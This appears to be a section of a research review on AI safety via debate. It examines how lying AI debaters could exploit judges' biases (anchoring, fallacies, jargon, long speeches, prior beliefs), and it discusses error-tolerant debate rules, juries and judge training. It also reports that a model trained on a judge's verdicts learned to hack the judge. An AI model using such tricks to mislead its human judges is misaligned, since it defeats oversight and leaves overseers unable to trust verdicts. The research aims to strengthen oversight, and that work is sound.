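Even without optimal debaters, experimenters can find some of the judging mistakes that such debaters would exploit. They can pick a suspected weakness, such as a preference for long speeches, and write two versions of the same debate that differ only in whether one side exploits it. If judges choose that side 50% of the time in the plain version and 60% of the time in the other, exploiting the weakness raises that side's win rate by 10 percentage points.

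This method finds only weaknesses that somebody thought to test, and a trained liar may discover others before the experimenters do. The measured shift also doesn't necessarily mean that judge quality, Q, falls. Honest debaters may be able to warn the judge about long speeches, or make long speeches themselves, so that the judge is right as often as before. A trick lowers Q only if liars still gain from it when the honest debater makes its best reply.

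### Errors that a debater can cause

According to the safety case described earlier, random errors are less dangerous than systematic ones because random errors should average out over training, while debaters can learn to cause systematic ones. Suppose the correct side wins 75% of debates with some judge. If a random 10% of the verdicts are then flipped, the correct side still wins 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of debates, and it wins more than half as long as fewer than half of the verdicts are flipped.

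Training can make a systematic error more common. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model directly on a judge's verdicts, with no opposing debater, it learned to hack the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure likewise concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. UK AISI notes that learning theory usually treats a system's remaining failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, the model can control where they occur.

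Even so, random errors aren't always harmless. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who face a long series of questions and know only a list of rules the judge might follow. After each debate they learn the verdict but never the true answer. The two cooperate to find the right answers with as few mistakes as possible. Let d be the number of mistakes that even the best pair can't avoid when every verdict follows the judge's rule. If k verdicts break the rule, then on some problems any pair makes on the order of k × d mistakes.

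In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer after each question and that feedback is correct in all but k cases, the long-run error rate falls to the rate of wrong feedback. With 10,000 questions and 1% wrong feedback, the learner would make about 100 mistakes, plus a smaller number that matters less as the series gets longer. If d is 20, learning through debate could lead to about 2,000 mistakes on the same questions, an error rate of 20%.

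That bound allows the wrong verdicts to fall wherever they do most damage, so it doesn't settle whether random errors average out. Another example in the paper uses random errors. The right answer is either always yes or always no. Each debater has two possible arguments, so there are four possible exchanges on each question, and one of them leads the judge to the wrong verdict. The debaters don't know which one. With no other errors, they can find the truth after fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the series. But if the verdict is also wrong in a random third of the rounds, whatever they argue, and the misleading exchange is equally likely to be any of the four, a verdict is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The debaters then learn no more from it than from a coin flip. Lechner and colleagues prove that k random errors can cause 1.5k mistakes or more on average in this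 example.

So random errors average out only if the remaining verdicts still favour the truth. A judge can tolerate a lot of noise when right 95% of the time but very little when right 55% of the time. The result concerns cooperating debaters and specially constructed problems, so it is weak evidence about how much noise real debate training would tolerate. It is still a good reason to report a judge's random errors rather than subtract them from the total as harmless.

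### Four tricks in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges for four suspected weaknesses. Language models argued about four detective stories with known solutions before a judge who hadn't read the story. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence.

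The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a single weakness. One version exploited anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. The other three used logical fallacies (such as a straw man or a false dilemma), professional-sounding jargon, and longer speeches. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones (four tricks, two sides and two variants), for 68 debates in all. The 369 participants judged one debate each and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

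The first speaker won 67% of debates when its own speeches contained the trick and 50% when its opponent's did, a difference of 17 percentage points. Using the trick gives an estimated advantage of about half that over a debate without tricks.

| Trick | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
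| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Longer speeches | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the shift for each individual trick is not. Each trick had at most 80 judges, too few to tell which tricks work or whether one works better than another.

The tricks probably look stronger in this experiment than they would in a real debate, because Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate. If the rewritten argument contained a false dilemma, the opponent's rebuttal still answered the old argument and never mentioned the false dilemma. The theory of debate relies on opponents exposing such tricks, so the experiment measures how far a trick moves the judge when nobody points it out. In terms of the bracket described earlier, the honest strategy is fixed and also unable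 to react. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so judges may have been justified in finding them more convincing.

Liu and colleagues screened every manipulated debate with six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Because of this selection, 8.6 points overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or long-windedness. But it likely understates what the best use of these tricks could achieve, because an optimal liar would also discard the versions that don't work, and would select much more strictly by using the actual judge instead of six models.

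The tricks were also less effective because the debaters used only one at a time, had no training in using them, and knew nothing about the judge. A liar who could combine all four, or choose the one that a particular judge falls for, might do much better.

The participants also found the cases very hard. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall. Judges this unsure are easy to sway. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a trick multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, and going from 50% to 58.6% multiplies them by about 1.4. If a liar used the same trick on a judge who would otherwise be right 90% of the time, the judge's odds of being right would fall from 9 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1, and accuracy would fall to about 86%.

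Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between 63% and 41% as an advantage of speaking first. However, they never swapped the speaking order within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories where the accuser spoke first may have been easier to solve.

Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a trick may protect a judge from it, or, because the question came after the verdict, people may have been quicker to call a speaker manipulative once they had decided against that speaker.

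### Judges who start with a false belief

An optimal liar would also exploit what a judge already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* sorted 507 people by whether their general belief about a topic was true or false. One false belief was that humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each condition had roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. The debate was then about a narrower question on which the general belief would mislead them.

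Balancing the judges' initial beliefs prevents a misleading result. Suppose debate only strengthens whatever a judge already believes. If 80% of the judges start with the right belief, about 80% of the verdicts will be correct, and debate will look effective. If only half do, accuracy will stay near 50%.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6% with debate, but it didn't rise with a single consultant. The debates corrected far more people than they misled.

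Debate had mixed effects on model judges, which an average over the balanced design can hide. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false general belief, debate barely changed its overall accuracy, from 52.3% to 50.8%. But accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false belief, so debate pushed both groups further towards what they already believed. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some judges may have kept their beliefs because they were following instructions.

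The human result is weak evidence about optimal play. The debaters had no debate training, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. They didn't know what the judge believed, so liars couldn't appeal to it. They also had to argue in line with the general true or false belief throughout, so a liar couldn't switch to a subtler story that conceded most of the facts. These limits probably made the liars less persuasive, but the word limit also restricted the honest debaters, who might have corrected more people with more space. The researchers acknowledge that debates about fixed, assigned statements test a judge's average performance, not the worst performance a debater could cause.

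In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) compared judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people are likely to have firmer opinions than on supersonic aircraft. According to the later paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did better than consultancy in that study, although people started out more accurate and gained less from debate than in the newer one. Rahman and colleagues also gave some models human-like personas, and these models judged more accurately than both people and the same models without personas. The newer study found no such advantage when it gave models beliefs. The effect of a persona on a model may therefore be a poor guide to how prejudice affects people.

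### Debate rules that allow for unknown errors

No list of tested weaknesses will be complete, so some researchers want debate rules that tolerate errors nobody has found. UK AISI's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob against it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions the judge could face. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

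Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's claim rests on the judge's answer to one question, Bob marks it and wins. If it follows from a majority of 21 answers, all in her favour, he would have to mark 11, which is one more than he can. This protects the developer against false answers, but it also loses some true ones, because Bob wins some debates in which the judge made no mistake.

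In practice, Bob can't list every question he wants to mark. UK AISI suggests making a copy of him at the start, called Cliff, and asking a fresh copy of Cliff whether to mark each question as it arises. The developer tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and it isn't clear how to avoid that.

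A reader of the post raised a more basic problem. The questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Bob could then mark every relevant question, and Alice would lose no matter how good her case was.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which questions are used to test it. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters may steer nearly every debate towards that 1%. Accuracy on a random sample of ordinary questions could therefore be much higher than accuracy on the questions debaters choose. UK AISI points out that the developer can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Experimenters should collect the final disputes from debates between their best debaters and measure the judge's accuracy on those.

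Measuring ε still requires correct answers. One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to pay larger teams with more expertise and time for better answers, then compare the judge's answers with theirs. Another is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This second approach sets ε by how high it can go while the debates remain useful, so the true error rate could be higher.

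### When a jury helps

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a diverse jury could make a judge's systematic errors harder to exploit, but that a jury won't help if its members share a bias.

The case for juries goes back to a theorem by Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose five judges decide independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The probability that three, four or all five are right is

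10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%.

If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. As more judges are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews later versions with more realistic assumptions, including some versions that deal with shared evidence. Judges of the same debate always share evidence because they all read the same transcript.

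The theorem fails when judges share biases, because their mistakes then fall on the same questions. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on seven questions in ten and 25% of the time on the other three, where a common misconception misleads most people. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. A jury of five is right about 90% of the time on the easy questions and 10% on the misleading ones, or 66% overall. Even a jury of a million could reach only 70%. But the misleading questions matter most under optimal play, and the jury does worse on them than a single judge. A liar who can steer the debate to those questions wins 75% of the time against one judge and about 90% against five.

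In the human experiment with balanced beliefs, most of the gain in group accuracy seems to come from the debates rather than from voting. When individual verdicts were combined into groups with equal votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). But individual verdicts in nearly the same data were already right about 61% of the time after the debates. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 66% by majority vote. The equal-vote result is lower, which could mean that the judges shared some mistakes, but the sample is too small to tell. The percentages imply 72 groups, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points.

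Confidence was informative in that study. Only 28% of verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but those were right 75% of the time. A trained liar would have a reason to make confidence less informative, because making one juror wrongly certain helps the liar more than making two mildly doubtful. Consultants in the same study made people more confident without making them more accurate.

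Discussion among the jurors after the debate didn't improve people's accuracy (63.0% before discussion, 62.2% after). Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it spread errors. In juries of three who had to reach a consensus, jurors in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and jurors in the majority 5% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In juries of seven drawn at random from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it slightly lowered accuracy in juries of seven copies of the same model. The diverse juries also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement could come from either difference. The researchers didn't test simple voting with diverse juries, the combination that Condorcet's argument supports.

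### Selecting and training judges

If some judges are much better than others, choosing the better ones may help more than adding jurors. With one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are each right 60% of the time, all independent, a simple majority is right only 79% of the time. The best rule gives each vote a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that judge's accuracy. In this example, the 90% judge's vote outweighs the other four combined, so the jury is right 90% of the time. The rule gives a negative weight to any judge who is usually wrong, as *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) notes, so that judge's vote counts for the other side. But a judge who is right 75% of the time on one kind of question and 25% on another needs a separate weight for each.

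Selecting judges by their scores also selects for luck. Suppose 100 judges are all right 80% of the time and each judges 20 debates. The ten with the best scores will average about 94%, but they will still be right only 80% of the time on new questions. Selection may also matter less for debate than for consultancy, since Khan and colleagues found smaller differences between human judges in debate.

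Training can replace one systematic error with another. If a judge practises on debates in which only liars use jargon, the judge may learn to reject anyone who uses it, including an honest debater who needs a technical term. Experimenters can prevent this by having honest debaters use the trick as often as liars do, as Liu and colleagues did. The judge then can't use the trick to identify the liar and has to look at the evidence. In their experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people weren't assigned that focus, and more careful people may have been more likely to adopt it.

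Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from research on courts, where such aids have made different judges' decisions more consistent. This would reduce random error, but a checklist that omits something important would lead every juror to overlook it.

Michael and colleagues expect that penalising debaters for exposed lies will become more useful as debaters get stronger. A liar who can lose the whole debate over one false statement has to be careful with every sentence. But the rule also lets liars win by convincing the judge that their opponent's honest mistake was a lie.

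In very small games, experimenters can train a judge against debaters that play perfectly. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, and a computer works out exactly which cells the debaters should show this judge. The judge then trains on the resulting debates and learns to judge approximately optimally. With debates in ordinary language, experimenters can train judges only against the tricks they have thought of and the debaters they have. Because optimal play depends on the judge, they also have to retrain the debaters afterwards to see what new weaknesses the judge has acquired.

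Many basic questions about training people remain open. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda, asks whether judges do better with more time to reflect, whether they can tell which questions are worth the extra time, and which questions they should put to a more capable model.

### Questions without known answers

A judge learns from feedback on questions with known answers, but developers need verdicts on questions without them. The closest result in the balanced-belief study comes from participants who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50.6% before the debate, so there may have been no transfer. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that people could apply a fact they had learned about supersonic aircraft to another question, not that they had become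 better at judging debates.

A more relevant experiment would train judges with feedback in one field, such as physics puzzles, and test them without feedback in another, such as history, where the experimenters know the answers. The test debates should include both new and familiar tricks. If trained judges beat untrained ones only on familiar tricks, they have learned to recognise those tricks. Success across several unrelated fields would make transfer to unanswered questions more plausible, but those questions may differ from all the test fields in whatever makes them unanswerable.

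Experimenters can measure some weaknesses without knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues' 8.6 points come from comparing how often people chose the first speaker when each side used the trick. The calculation doesn't depend on who the culprit was, so it would work just as well for a dispute about whether a new safety method is sound. Experimenters also don't need the answer to test the effect of swapping the speaking order or rewording a claim without changing its meaning. UK AISI wants experiments on how such small changes affect debates with people and knows of no earlier work on this. If a judge's verdict changes with the wording in 5% of physics debates and 30% of debates about safety methods, the judge's accuracy on physics is a poor guide to its accuracy on safety methods.

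A judge can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge who badly wants a new safety method to work may approve it regardless of the wording or who speaks first.
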